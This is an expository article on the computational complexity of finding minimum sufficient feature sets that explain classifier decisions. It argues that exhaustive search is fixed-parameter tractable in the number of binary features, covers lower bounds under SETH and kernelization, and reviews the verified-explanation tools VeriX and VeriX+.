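# The number of input features as a parameter in the complexity of explaining classifiers

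## Explaining a decision by a set of features

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Each input is a list of features, one of which might be the applicant's income. One way to explain a single decision is to find a set of features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take. Short explanations are easier to use, so the computational task is to find a smallest such set.

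For many kinds of classifier that task is hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. But if there are only a few features and each has two possible values, a computer can try every possibility, even when the classifier is very large. Whether the task is feasible therefore depends on whether the number of features, n, is small for the classifiers that people want explained, or can be made small by describing the input in other terms.

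### A loan classifier with four features

Suppose a bank describes each applicant by four yes/no features: an income above some threshold, a permanent job, a guarantor, and a clean repayment record. Its classifier returns "approve" when the record is clean and the applicant also has either the income or both the job and the guarantor:

f = record AND (income OR (job AND guarantor)).

An applicant has "yes" on all four features, and the bank approves the loan. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives the standard definition of an explanation for such a decision. A set S of features is sufficient for an input x if f returns the same class for every input that agrees with x on S. The features in S keep their values, and the rest, called the released features, may take any values. Other authors call a sufficient set a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation.

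Four features have sixteen subsets. We can immediately rule out the eight that leave out the record, because a bad record leads to refusal whatever the values of the other features. The other eight need a little more checking.

| Features kept | What happens when the others vary | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| record | refusal if income, job and guarantor are all "no" | no |
| job, record | refusal if income and guarantor are "no" | no |
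| guarantor, record | refusal if income and job are "no" | no |
| income, record | approval in all four cases | yes |
| income, job, record | approval in both cases | yes |
| income, guarantor, record | approval in both cases | yes |
| job, guarantor, record | approval in both cases | yes |
| all four | nothing varies | yes |

Five sets are sufficient, including the full set, which is always sufficient. Two of the five are minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped without losing sufficiency: {income, record} and {job, guarantor, record}. Only {income, record} is minimum, meaning that no other sufficient set has fewer features. The literature often writes "subset-minimal" for minimal and "cardinally minimal" for minimum. Most of the computational difficulty comes from requiring a minimum set rather than a minimal one.

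A contrastive set, by contrast, is a set of features whose values can be changed, with all others kept fixed, so that the classifier produces a different class. For the approved applicant, the minimal contrastive sets are {record}, {income, job} and {income, guarantor}. Losing the income alone doesn't change the decision, because the applicant still qualifies through the job and the guarantor.

Sufficient and contrastive sets determine each other. A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every contrastive set, because otherwise all the features needed to flip the decision would be free to vary. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes the relation as a minimal hitting set duality, meaning that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that "hit" every contrastive set. In the loan example, any set that hits {record}, {income, job} and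 {income, guarantor} must contain the record and either the income or both the job and the guarantor. The minimal sets that do so are the two in the table.

The strict definition covers every combination of released values, including combinations that no applicant has ever had, and Bassan and colleagues note that critics find the resulting explanations too large or uninformative. The usual fix is to require only that the class stay the same with probability at least δ when the released features are drawn at random. If each released feature is "yes" or "no" with equal chance, keeping the record alone preserves the approval with probability 5/8, so at δ = 0.6 a single feature is enough. Under this weaker definition, however, adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. For an applicant who has everything except a permanent job, keeping the record again gives 5/8, but keeping both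 the record and the "no" for a permanent job gives only 1/2. Under the strict definition, a sufficient set always stays sufficient when a feature is added. The results below concern the strict definition.

### Many candidates, and a check for each

A direct search for a minimum sufficient set has two nested loops. The outer loop goes through all 2^n candidate sets, which is 16 sets for four features and about a million for twenty. The inner loop checks whether a given set is sufficient. A naive check tries every combination of values of the released features, so if s out of n yes/no features are kept, it tries 2^(n−s) combinations. For some classifiers, only one of the two loops is slow.

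Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard each part is for three kinds of classifier with yes/no features. The easiest is the linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Both parts then take polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input size), because one can rank the features by how strongly each supports the decision, and if any set of k features is sufficient, the k strongest are too.

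A decision tree is a branching series of questions about single features that ends in a class. It is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient to explain a tree's decision, but hard to find a small sufficient set. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani et al., 2025) describes a check that removes every branch contradicting the value of a feature in the set, then tests whether the remaining end points all have the same class. This avoids trying every combination of values for the other features. Yet Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it; almost nobody expects a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. The number of candidate sets is therefore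 enough to make the problem hard, even though each set is quick to check.

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is also hard for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues showed that this check is coNP-complete. A single combination of released values that changes the class refutes sufficiency, but finding one, or proving that none exists, may require searching exponentially many combinations. Finding a minimum sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP. Roughly, it would remain as hard as an NP-complete problem even with a device that answered every NP question instantly. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) treats each check as a query to a neural-network verifier, a program that proves properties of a network over a whole region of inputs. Each query is NP-hard, and the search may need exponentially many of them. If the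 network sums a separate function of each feature, however, the search needs only a linear number of queries. Refaeli and colleagues proved that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again once each summed function may depend on some constant number of features.

Finding a minimal set takes much less computation than finding a minimum one. The procedure starts with all n features and goes through them once, dropping a feature whenever a check confirms that the rest are still sufficient. This takes n checks, and for a decision tree the whole procedure is polynomial. However, the result depends on the order in which the features are tried. In the loan example, trying income first leads to {job, guarantor, record}, while trying job first leads to {income, record}. With four features, these sets differ in size by only one, but the procedure does not limit the difference to that, and its output does not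 show how far the set is from the minimum size.

These results all describe the worst case. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* points to families of classifiers for which computing one explanation is hard in theory but efficient in practice. According to the paper, however, computing smallest explanations is not computationally realistic.

### What a parameter is

The statements so far measure running time against a single number, the size N of the whole input. For an explanation problem, N includes the description of the classifier, so a network with ten features and a million weights counts as a large input. Parameterized complexity also measures running time against a parameter p, which records one aspect of the instance, such as the size of the solution sought or the depth of a formula. The hope is that running time grows exponentially only in p, so that N can be large.

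The textbook *Parameterized Algorithms* (Cygan, Fomin and colleagues, 2016) introduces parameterized complexity with the example of a bar that expects 1,000 guests. The doorman knows which pairs will fight and must prevent every fight by turning away at most ten people. Trying every subset of guests would take about 10^301 attempts, and trying only the subsets of ten would still take about 2.6 × 10^23. However, preventing a fight always requires turning away one of the two people involved. The doorman can therefore pick any pair that would still fight, try excluding each person in turn, and repeat. Each choice uses up one of the ten exclusions, so there are at most 2^10 sequences of choices. Although the problem is NP-complete, this method takes about ten million steps for this bar, which a phone could complete in a moment.

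Stripped of the story, there are three cases to tell apart. The numbers below leave out constant factors.

| Dependence on p and N | N = 1,000, p = 10 | N = 1,000, p = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^p × N | about 10^6 steps | about 10^9 steps |
| N^p | 10^30 steps | 10^60 steps |
| NP-hard at a fixed p | no polynomial bound known | no polynomial bound known |

With p = 10 and N = 1,000, 2^p × N is about 10^6 and N^p is 10^30. At a billion steps a second, the first takes about a millisecond and the second some 30 trillion years. Both are polynomial in N when p is held constant, so a polynomial running time can still be impractical. Other problems are NP-hard even at a fixed p. One example is colouring the nodes of a network so that no two linked nodes share a colour, with the number of colours as the parameter. This problem is already NP-complete for three colours, so knowing that the number is small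 does not help.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(p) × N^c, where f may grow arbitrarily fast but the exponent c does not depend on p. It is in XP if the exponent may grow with p, as in N^p, so every FPT problem is also in XP. *Parameterized Algorithms*, a survey chapter by Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues with the same title as the textbook, explains that NP-hardness at a fixed p cannot be used to show that an XP problem is not FPT, because an XP problem is polynomial at every fixed p. Researchers instead use a sequence of classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. A problem is W[t]-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in W[t]. Complexity theorists believe that no such problem is FPT, but this is unproven, as is the belief that P differs from NP.

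FPT confines the exponential part of the running time to the parameter p, but it does not guarantee a fast algorithm. With f(p) = 2^p and p = 100, the million steps in the table become about 10^33.

Whether a problem is FPT also depends on the choice of parameter. Finding a clique, a group of k nodes in a network that are all linked to one another, is W[1]-hard when the parameter is k. Fomin and colleagues point out that the same problem is FPT when the parameter is Δ, the largest number of links at any node, because the rest of a clique lies among the neighbours of any node in it. One can therefore take each node in turn and try every subset of its neighbours, of which there are at most 2^Δ.

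### The usual parameters, and n

The obvious parameter for explanations is their size, since people want short ones. For decision trees, finding a minimum explanation is in XP with this parameter, because an algorithm can try every set of at most k features, roughly n^k of them, and check each one quickly. Ordyniak and colleagues proved that the problem is also W[1]-hard, so a real improvement on that enumeration is unlikely. *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (2023) gives a similar result for a black-box classifier when the explanation only has to hold over a list of already classified examples. The problem is still W[2]-hard in explanation size, even though checking a set takes only a single pass through the list.

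For classifiers made of if-then rules, limiting the size of an explanation does not make finding one tractable. Even checking whether the empty set is sufficient is coNP-hard, because it amounts to checking whether the classifier ever returns the other class. However, Ordyniak and colleagues prove an FPT result for a single rule-based classifier when the parameter is the number of rules.

Another common choice of parameter is ensemble size, the number of classifiers that vote on a decision. A small group of trees can be merged into one tree, on which the drop-one-feature procedure finds a minimal sufficient set. But merging r trees with m end points each may produce as many as m^r end points, so ten trees with a hundred end points each could give 10^20. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) also reports that explaining small ensembles of trees is tractable, but explaining ensembles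 of even a constant number of linear models is not. The result for trees cannot extend to minimum sufficient sets, which are hard to find even for one tree. Bounding the number of layers in a neural network does not help either, because the hardness proofs of Barceló and colleagues need only a small fixed number of layers.

Ordyniak and colleagues do not list the number of features, n, among their main parameters, but it is a natural candidate. Cygan and colleagues use its counterpart in logic, the number of variables in a formula, as a standard example of a parameter. Since no explanation can contain more than n features, a small n restricts the instance more than a small explanation does and gives an algorithm more to exploit.

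Cygan and colleagues say that a problem should be FPT in a successful parameter, and that the parameter should typically be small on the inputs that arise in some application. With yes/no features, exhaustive search easily meets the first condition. Whether the number of features is typically small depends on the data people classify.

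## Why exhaustive search is tractable when features are few and binary

A minimum sufficient set depends only on which class the classifier gives to each possible input. With n yes/no features there are 2^n inputs, so an algorithm can evaluate the classifier on all of them and then find the set using only the list of answers.

### Evaluating each input once

The two nested loops of the direct search put each feature in one of three states: kept, released but unchanged, or released and changed. The search goes through every combination of these states, so it evaluates the classifier 3^n times for n features. That is 81 evaluations for the loan classifier's four features and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

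Nearly all of that work is repetition. The direct search evaluates the applicant's input x once for every candidate set, which is 2^n times. A better algorithm evaluates each input once and stores the result. Since every feature has two values, the set of features in which an input differs from x, called a set of flips, identifies that input. The algorithm has four steps.

1. For every set of flips T, evaluate the classifier on x with the features in T flipped, and mark T if the class changes.
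2. Go through the features one by one. For feature i, look at every set that contains i, and mark it if the same set without i has a mark.
3. For every set S, look up the set of features outside S. S is sufficient exactly when that set has no mark.
4. Return the smallest sufficient S.

After step 2, a set R has a mark exactly when step 1 marked some subset of R. After the pass for feature i, R has a mark if step 1 marked a subset T that contains every feature of R except possibly some of the first i. If T contains i, R already had its mark before this pass. If T does not contain i, then R without i already had a mark, and the pass copies it to R. After all n passes, T can be any subset of R. Step 3 then follows from the definition of sufficiency, because releasing R can change the decision only if flipping some subset of R does.

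The algorithm needs 2^n evaluations and n × 2^(n−1) look-ups. For twenty features, that is about a million evaluations and ten million look-ups, compared with 3.5 billion evaluations for the direct search. However, the algorithm has to store one bit for every set, about 130 kilobytes at n = 20, while the direct search stores almost nothing.

### The loan classifier again

For the applicant with "yes" on all four features, step 1 marks eleven of the sixteen sets. Eight of them contain the record, and the others are {income, job}, {income, guarantor} and {income, job, guarantor}. The five unmarked sets are the empty set, {income}, {job}, {guarantor} and {job, guarantor}. The features outside each unmarked set form one of the five sufficient sets in the earlier table. Step 2 adds no marks because a further flip can only hurt an applicant with "yes" on every feature, so every set containing a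 marked set is already marked.

An applicant with everything except a permanent job shows why step 2 is necessary. Flipping the income alone leads to refusal, but flipping the income and the job together leads to approval, because the applicant then has both a job and a guarantor. Step 1 therefore does not mark the set {income, job}, although releasing those two features puts the approval at risk. The table leaves out the eight sets that contain the record, all of which step 1 marks.

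| Features flipped | Decision | Mark after step 1 | Mark after step 2 | Features kept | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | approve | no | no | all four | yes |
| job | approve | no | no | income, guarantor, record | yes |
| guarantor | approve | no | no | income, job, record | yes |
| job, guarantor | approve | no | no | income, record | yes |
| income | refuse | yes | yes | job, guarantor, record | no |
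| income, job | approve | no | yes | guarantor, record | no |
| income, guarantor | refuse | yes | yes | job, record | no |
| income, job, guarantor | refuse | yes | yes | record | no |

The minimum sufficient set is again {income, record}, and for this applicant it is also the only minimal one.

Ordyniak and colleagues give a small example that can be used to check the method. It is a list of rules over three features, a, b and c. The list returns 0 if a and b are both 1; otherwise it returns 1 if a and c are both 0; otherwise it returns 0 if b is 0 and c is 1; otherwise it returns 1. The input to explain has a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and its class is 0. Step 1 marks {b}, {c}, {a, c} and {b, c}. Step 2 adds {a, b} and {a, b, c}, which leaves only the empty set and {a} unmarked. The sufficient sets are therefore {b, c} and the full set. This matches the paper, which gives {b, c} as the only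 sufficient set of at most two features.

### Other explanations from the same table

The smallest set marked in step 1 is a minimum contrastive set. Flipping all its features at once must change the class, because if the class changed with one of them left unflipped, that feature could be dropped to give a smaller contrastive set. Ordyniak and colleagues use this fact to find small contrastive sets without a full table. Their algorithm flips every set of at most k features, which takes roughly n^k evaluations, and it works for any classifier that runs in polynomial time. With twenty features and k = 3, it needs 1,350 evaluations. Sufficient sets allow no such shortcut in general, since confirming that three of twenty features are sufficient may require checking all 131,072 inputs that agree with x on those three.

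The table also works for the weaker, probabilistic definition of sufficiency if each released feature is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Step 1 then writes a 1 for each set that changes the class and a 0 for each set that does not. Step 2 adds these numbers instead of copying marks, so each set R ends up with a count of its subsets that change the class. For the applicant who has everything, the count for {income, job, guarantor} is 3 out of 8, so keeping only the record preserves the class with probability 5/8, as found earlier. Adding a feature can destroy sufficiency under this definition, but the algorithm still finds a smallest sufficient set because it checks every set.

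Shapley values explain a decision by giving each feature a share of it. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the calculation starts from a fixed baseline, such as an applicant with "no" on every feature, and switches the features one at a time to their present values. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output at the moment that feature switches, taken over all n! possible orders. Write v(S) for the output (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) when the features in S have their present values and all others have their baseline values. The share of feature i is then

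φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i. Every v(S) is the classifier's output on one of the 2^n inputs, so the table already contains it. Computing all n shares takes n × 2^(n−1) subtractions.

For the applicant with "yes" on everything and the all-"no" baseline, the Shapley values are 7/12 for the record, 3/12 for the income, and 1/12 each for the job and the guarantor. The job has a nonzero value because it completes the approval in two of the 24 orders, those in which the record and the guarantor come earlier and the income comes later. The minimum sufficient set {income, record} omits the job and the guarantor despite their nonzero values, because Shapley values and sufficient sets capture different information about the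 same table.

The stored classes do not depend on the applicant, so explaining another decision requires new look-ups but no further evaluations. Ordyniak and colleagues also study global explanations, which are combinations of feature values that guarantee a class for every matching input. For the loan classifier, "income yes, record yes" guarantees approval. Each feature can be "yes", "no" or open, so there are 3^n combinations. We can check these in order of the number of open features, fewest first, because a combination with an open feature guarantees a class exactly when both ways of filling in that feature guarantee it. This takes 2^n evaluations and about 3^n look-ups.

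### Why the type of classifier does not matter

Let N be the size of the classifier's description, and suppose one evaluation takes time N^c for some constant c. The table algorithm runs in time proportional to 2^n × (N^c + n). The exponential factor depends only on n, the number of features, so finding a minimum sufficient set is fixed-parameter tractable in n.

The argument covers every classifier that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, for which the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general. With n binary features, there are at most 2^n candidate sets and at most 2^n combinations of released values. Having a million weights makes a network slower to evaluate but does not add inputs. The table relies on features being binary, because with three or more values per feature, a set of flips no longer identifies a single input.

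The result is so simple that it hardly needs a theorem, which may be why Ordyniak and colleagues do not list n among their parameters. This is an inference, but a related problem gives it some support. *The Computational Complexity of Concise Hypersphere Classification* (Eiben, Ganian and colleagues, 2023) studies how to find a sphere that contains every blue point and no red point, when all coordinates are 0 or 1 and distance is the number of coordinates in which two points differ. The problem is NP-hard even with only two red points. With d coordinates, however, there are only 2^d possible centres, and each is easy to test by checking whether the farthest blue point is closer than the nearest red one. The paper's overview of results lists this as "FPT (trivial)".

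They also call the result "somewhat unsatisfying" because a small d is a highly restrictive condition and the algorithm ignores whether the centre is concise, meaning that it has few coordinates equal to 1. For sufficient sets, only the first objection applies. The table returns a shortest sufficient set, but the algorithm is still useful only when n is small.

### Explaining from a data set

*The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* studies the case where the only information available about a classifier is a list of inputs it has already classified. A set of features explains the class of an input x if every listed example with a different class differs from x in at least one of those features. The paper calls such a set an anchor. An anchor's coverage is the number of other examples that share x's class and x's values on the anchor's features. The task is to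 find an anchor with at most k features and at least a required coverage.

An example in the paper has six features with whole-number values. Three of the listed examples have a different class from x, and they differ from x in features {1, 4, 5, 6}, {3, 5, 6} and {1, 3, 4, 6}. An anchor must contain at least one feature from each of these sets. Feature 6 is in all three, so {6} is the smallest anchor, but only one of the four other examples in x's class agrees with x on it. The anchor {1, 3} has one more feature and covers all four.

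If coverage does not matter, this is exactly the Hitting Set problem of finding at most k elements that include at least one from each set in a given family. Conversely, any family of sets over n elements gives a data set with n yes/no features. In this data set, x has "no" for every feature, and each set in the family becomes one example of the other class, with "yes" on exactly the elements of that set. The anchors for x are then the hitting sets of the family. Since Hitting Set is W[2]-hard, the paper's W[2]-hardness result for k follows.

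The simplest algorithm checks every set of at most k features against the examples, which takes time proportional to n^k × k times the number of examples. A faster algorithm works when every example of another class differs from x in at most δ features, for some small δ. It picks an example that its current set does not exclude, tries each of the at most δ features that could exclude it, and repeats, which gives at most δ^k sequences of choices. For δ = 10 and k = 5 that is 100,000, whereas a thousand features have about 8 × 10^12 subsets of size five. The paper mentions earlier observations that such differences tend to be surprisingly small in real data. But k must also be small, because the problem remains NP-hard even when δ = 2.

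The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in n alone, because neither k nor δ can exceed n and the paper's algorithm handles small δ and k. The table algorithm gives a better bound. In step 1 it marks the difference set of each example whose class differs from x's, and the remaining steps stay the same. Another n passes, with addition in place of copying, compute the coverage of every set from the examples that share x's class. The algorithm reads the data only once. With a million examples and twenty features, it reads twenty million values and then does about twenty million look-ups and additions, whereas comparing every set of features with every example would take about 10^12 comparisons.

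Features with many values take no more computation here than yes/no features, because the search only checks whether an example has the same value as x. The guarantee is weaker, though, because an anchor excludes only the counterexamples on the list. The classifier may still give a different class to an unlisted input that agrees with x on the anchor.

### Can an algorithm beat 2^n?

An algorithm that can only submit inputs to the classifier and read off the classes needs 2^n evaluations in the worst case. If the classifier returns the same class for every input, the empty set is sufficient, but an algorithm that has skipped even one input cannot be certain of this, because that input might have had the other class. Any faster exact method must therefore use the classifier's description.

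For methods that do so, the evidence against a large improvement is conditional on the assumed hardness of CNF-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas in conjunctive normal form. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several variables to have a stated value, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments to n variables takes 2^n steps, times a polynomial. Cygan, Dell and colleagues (2011), in *On Problems as Hard as CNF-SAT*, note that the fastest algorithms known to them do not lower the base of that exponential below 2. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), for every ε < 1 there is a clause length at which no algorithm decides satisfiability in time 2^(εn).

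A substantially faster algorithm for minimum sufficient sets would refute SETH. A formula with n variables is also a classifier with n yes/no features. If it returns "true" on an arbitrarily chosen input x, it is satisfiable. If it returns "false", the minimum sufficient set for x is empty exactly when the formula is false on every input, and therefore unsatisfiable. An algorithm that finds minimum sufficient sets in (2 − ε)^n steps, for some fixed ε > 0, would therefore decide satisfiability equally fast, up to a polynomial factor. The argument applies even to classifiers made of if-then rules, because each clause can be written as a rule that returns "false" when the input violates the clause, with "true" as the default.

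The reduction from satisfiability relies on the difficulty of checking a set, so it does not apply to decision trees, for which checking is easy. A reduction from Hitting Set works for trees instead. Given m non-empty sets over n elements, one can build a tree that returns "no" exactly when the features with value "yes" form one of the m sets. The tree compares the input with the m patterns feature by feature and returns "yes" as soon as every pattern is ruled out, so it needs at most m × n questions. It classifies the input with "no" on every feature as "yes". For this input, the marked sets of flips are the m given sets, so the sufficient sets are exactly their hitting sets. Ordyniak and colleagues call the ability to build such classifiers set-modelling, one of two properties from which they derive most of their hardness results.

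The tree has exactly one feature per element, so any lower bound for Hitting Set in terms of n carries over unchanged. Cygan and colleagues prove that, if SETH holds, no algorithm solves Hitting Set in time 2^(εn), times a polynomial, for any ε < 1. The difficult part of their proof is keeping the number of elements down. An easy reduction from satisfiability uses two elements for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". A formula with m variables then becomes a family over n = 2m elements, which would rule out only algorithms faster than about 1.41^n. Cygan and colleagues instead divide the variables into blocks of size p. They represent each pattern of truth values in a block by a choice of about half the elements from a slightly larger block of p + 2⌈log₂ p⌉ elements. For p = 1,001 that makes 1,021 elements, an overhead of 2%, and the overhead tends to zero as p grows. The family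 of sets becomes enormous for such a p, but p is a constant, so this does not affect the growth rate in n.

This bound is only as convincing as SETH, and Cygan and colleagues concede that there may be no consensus on SETH's plausibility. But they prove that a faster algorithm for Hitting Set, in the sense they define, exists exactly when SETH is false. Improving the base 2 for explanations would therefore also improve it for satisfiability with clauses of any fixed length, whether or not one believes SETH. The bound still allows savings that leave the base at 2, such as a factor of n. It also does not apply to special classes such as linear classifiers, for which a polynomial algorithm exists.

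### Shrinking the problem before searching

Simplifying the problem before solving it can also save time. In *Kernelization Lower Bounds through Colors and IDs*, Dom, Lokshtanov and Saurabh define a kernel as a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance into one that has the same answer and whose size depends only on the parameter.

Explanation problems with n binary features have a simple kernel. If the classifier's description is no longer than 2^n, its size is already bounded by a function of n, so it can stay as it is. If the description is longer, evaluating the classifier on all 2^n inputs takes time polynomial in the description's length, and the resulting list of classes can replace the classifier. For example, a network with ten features and a million weights becomes a list of 1,024 bits. The size of this kernel is exponential in n. A kernel of polynomial size, say n³ bits,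 would reduce any classifier with twenty features to about 8,000 bits, while the list of classes has about a million.

Complexity theorists consider such a small kernel very unlikely to exist. In their argument, Dom and colleagues merge many Hitting Set instances over the same n elements into one, which has a solution exactly when at least one of the originals does. They number the instances in binary and add a pair of new elements for each binary digit. A solution must take exactly one element from each pair. Each set of an original instance also receives one element from every pair, chosen by the digits of that instance's number. The new elements in a solution then hit all the sets of every instance but one, and the solution must hit the sets of the remaining instance with some of the original n elements.

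Numbering 2^n instances takes only n binary digits, so the merged instance has at most 3n elements. (With more than 2^n instances, solving each by exhaustive search takes time polynomial in their total length.) A polynomial kernel would compress the merged instance to a number of bits polynomial in n, far fewer than one per original instance, while preserving the answer. Earlier work that Dom and colleagues build on shows that this is possible only if the polynomial hierarchy, the sequence of classes that begins with NP and Σ₂ᵖ, collapses to its third level, which they describe as unlikely. The decision tree built from a family of sets extends the result to explanations, because a polynomial kernel for minimum sufficient sets of decision trees, with n as the parameter, would yield one for Hitting Set.

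A looser kind of preprocessing might turn the instance into a short instance of some other problem. *Instance Compression for the Polynomial Hierarchy and Beyond* uses the term instance compression for this. Fortnow and Santhanam show in *Infeasibility of instance compression and succinct PCPs for NP* that satisfiability does not allow it either, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The same holds for any kind of classifier that can express a formula in conjunctive normal form, because the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the empty set of features is sufficient for an input that it classifies as "false".

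A data set can be reduced to a smaller instance when its examples of other classes differ from x in only a few features. Dom and colleagues cite a kernel for Hitting Set of size k^O(δ), where δ is the size of the largest set. So if coverage does not matter and every example of another class differs from x in at most three features, the search for an anchor of at most k features reduces to an instance of size polynomial in k, however many features the data set has.

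## How many features images, text and tables have

Exhaustive search evaluates the classifier on each of the 2^n possible inputs, so its running time depends on n and on how long each evaluation takes. The figures in the table below are based on a billion evaluations a second and one stored bit per input.

| Yes/no features | Evaluations | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1 millisecond | 131 kilobytes |
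| 30 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1 second | 134 megabytes |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes | 137 gigabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days | 141 terabytes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 36.5 years | 144 petabytes |

Only small classifiers can be evaluated a billion times a second. Each evaluation of a neural network takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so a network with 8,000 weights needs 8 trillion multiplications a second to reach this rate, about what one graphics processor can do. With a million weights, the same processor covers seven fewer features in the same time. A thousand times as many processors would cover only ten more features. The practical limit is therefore between 30 and 50 yes/no features.

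### Tables

Many decisions in credit and medicine use tables that stay within this limit. The German credit data, a standard benchmark, describe each applicant by 20 attributes. The HELOC data from the credit-scoring company FICO describe applications for home-equity credit lines by 23 attributes, and the Wisconsin diagnostic data describe breast tumours by 30. The COMPAS questionnaire, which some US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, is larger, with 137 questions.

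But few of these columns hold yes/no values. An income or a tumour radius can take many values, and twenty columns with ten values each allow 10^20 inputs, which would take about 3,200 years to evaluate. Such a column counts as one yes/no feature only if the classifier does nothing with it except compare it with a single threshold, as the loan classifier does with income.

Shapley values with a fixed baseline avoid this problem. Each feature, even an amount of money, then takes only two values, the applicant's own and the baseline's, so 2^n evaluations are enough to explain one applicant. But *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) analyses SHAP, a form of Shapley values that replaces the single baseline with an average over a distribution of inputs. If that distribution is a list of 1,000 past applicants, explaining one applicant takes a second with 20 features and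 18 minutes with 30.

### Images and text

The next table gives the number of features for some common kinds of input. The text rows are based on a paragraph of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and embeddings of 768 numbers. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a language model.

| Input | Features | Candidate sets |
|---|---|---|
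| credit table | 20 | 10^6 |
| text, by position | 200 | 10^60 |
| greyscale digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 10^236 |
| small colour image, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10^925 |
| colour photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 10^45,313 |
| text, by embedding coordinate | 153,600 | 10^46,238 |
| text, by position and token | 10,000,000 | 10^3,010,300 |

Even if every pixel were either black or white, a classifier of 28 × 28 digit images would have far too many possible inputs to check one by one. A greyscale pixel usually has 256 possible values, which makes about 10^1,888 different images of that size.

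Counting each position in a text as a feature gives the fewest features and the most readable explanations, since each explanation is a list of words in the text. The amount of computation then depends on what may replace the released words. If only a blank "mask" token may replace them, each position has two possible values. Exhaustive search is then feasible for a twenty-token sentence, taking about a million evaluations, or about 17 minutes at a thousand per second. If any token may replace a released word, the same twenty positions allow about 10^94 sentences.

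Treating each pair of a position and a token as one yes/no feature gives each feature two values again, but almost all combinations of values for the ten million features are impossible because each position holds exactly one token. There are about as many embedding coordinates as colour values in a photograph. The coordinates are real numbers with no obvious meaning, so a reader would learn nothing from an explanation that named coordinate 412 of the seventh token.

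### Deleting one feature at a time

Tools that produce guaranteed explanations for images avoid enumerating every set of pixels. *VeriX* (2022) uses the drop-one-feature procedure, so a 784-pixel image takes 784 sufficiency checks instead of a search through 10^236 candidate sets. The resulting explanation is minimal but not necessarily the smallest possible.

VeriX also weakens the definition of sufficiency by letting each pixel outside the explanation change by at most a fixed amount ε, such as 5% of the brightness range, rather than take any value. The explanations become smaller, but they guarantee less. For one handwritten "0" in the paper, changing all pixels at once by up to 1% each never changes the classifier's answer, so the empty set is sufficient at ε = 1%.

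A neural-network verifier carries out each check. The networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear function of the pixels, and a linear program can quickly determine whether the class can change. A network with h ReLU neurons has at most 2^h patterns, so the exponential part of a check depends on the number of neurons, not the number of pixels. VeriX's fully connected digit classifier has 20 ReLU neurons and so at most about a million patterns.

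The result depends on the order of deletion, so VeriX measures how much the network's confidence changes when it alters each pixel alone, then tries to delete the least influential pixels first. On images of digits, this leaves 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order.

No efficient method can guarantee a sufficient set close to the minimum size for every network, unless standard beliefs in complexity theory are wrong. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that approximating the size of a minimum sufficient set within a factor of n^c, where n is the number of features, is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for every c below 1/2. For 784 pixels, this factor is below 28. They also extend the hardness of finding a minimum set from binary inputs to any discrete or continuous inputs. Both theorems concern the worst case, so they do not show how far a typical explanation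 is from the minimum.

### Running times on images

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares VeriX with a faster version, VeriX+, on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The table gives averages over the first 100 test images, leaving out those for which the empty set is sufficient. The value of ε is 5% for digits and 1% for the other two.

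| Classifier | Pixels | VeriX: pixels kept, time | VeriX+: pixels kept, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 784 | 187, 92 s | 180, 28 s |
| digits, convolutional | 784 | 106, 439 s | 101, 42 s |
| traffic signs, fully connected | 1,024 | 529, 615 s | 334, 150 s |
| traffic signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 569, 1,898 s | 356, 251 s |
| photographs, fully connected | 1,024 | 589, 438 s | 466, 239 s |
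| photographs, convolutional | 1,024 | 665, 1,617 s | 554, 371 s |

VeriX+ saves much of its time by releasing pixels in batches. It splits the ordered list of pixels in half and checks whether it can release the whole first half at once. If so, it moves on to the second half; if not, it splits the first half again. When it can release most pixels, a few checks cover long stretches of the list, but an image in which every pixel has to stay would take more checks than testing pixels one at a time. VeriX+ also tests the most likely alternative classes first, because a check ends once it finds one change of class.

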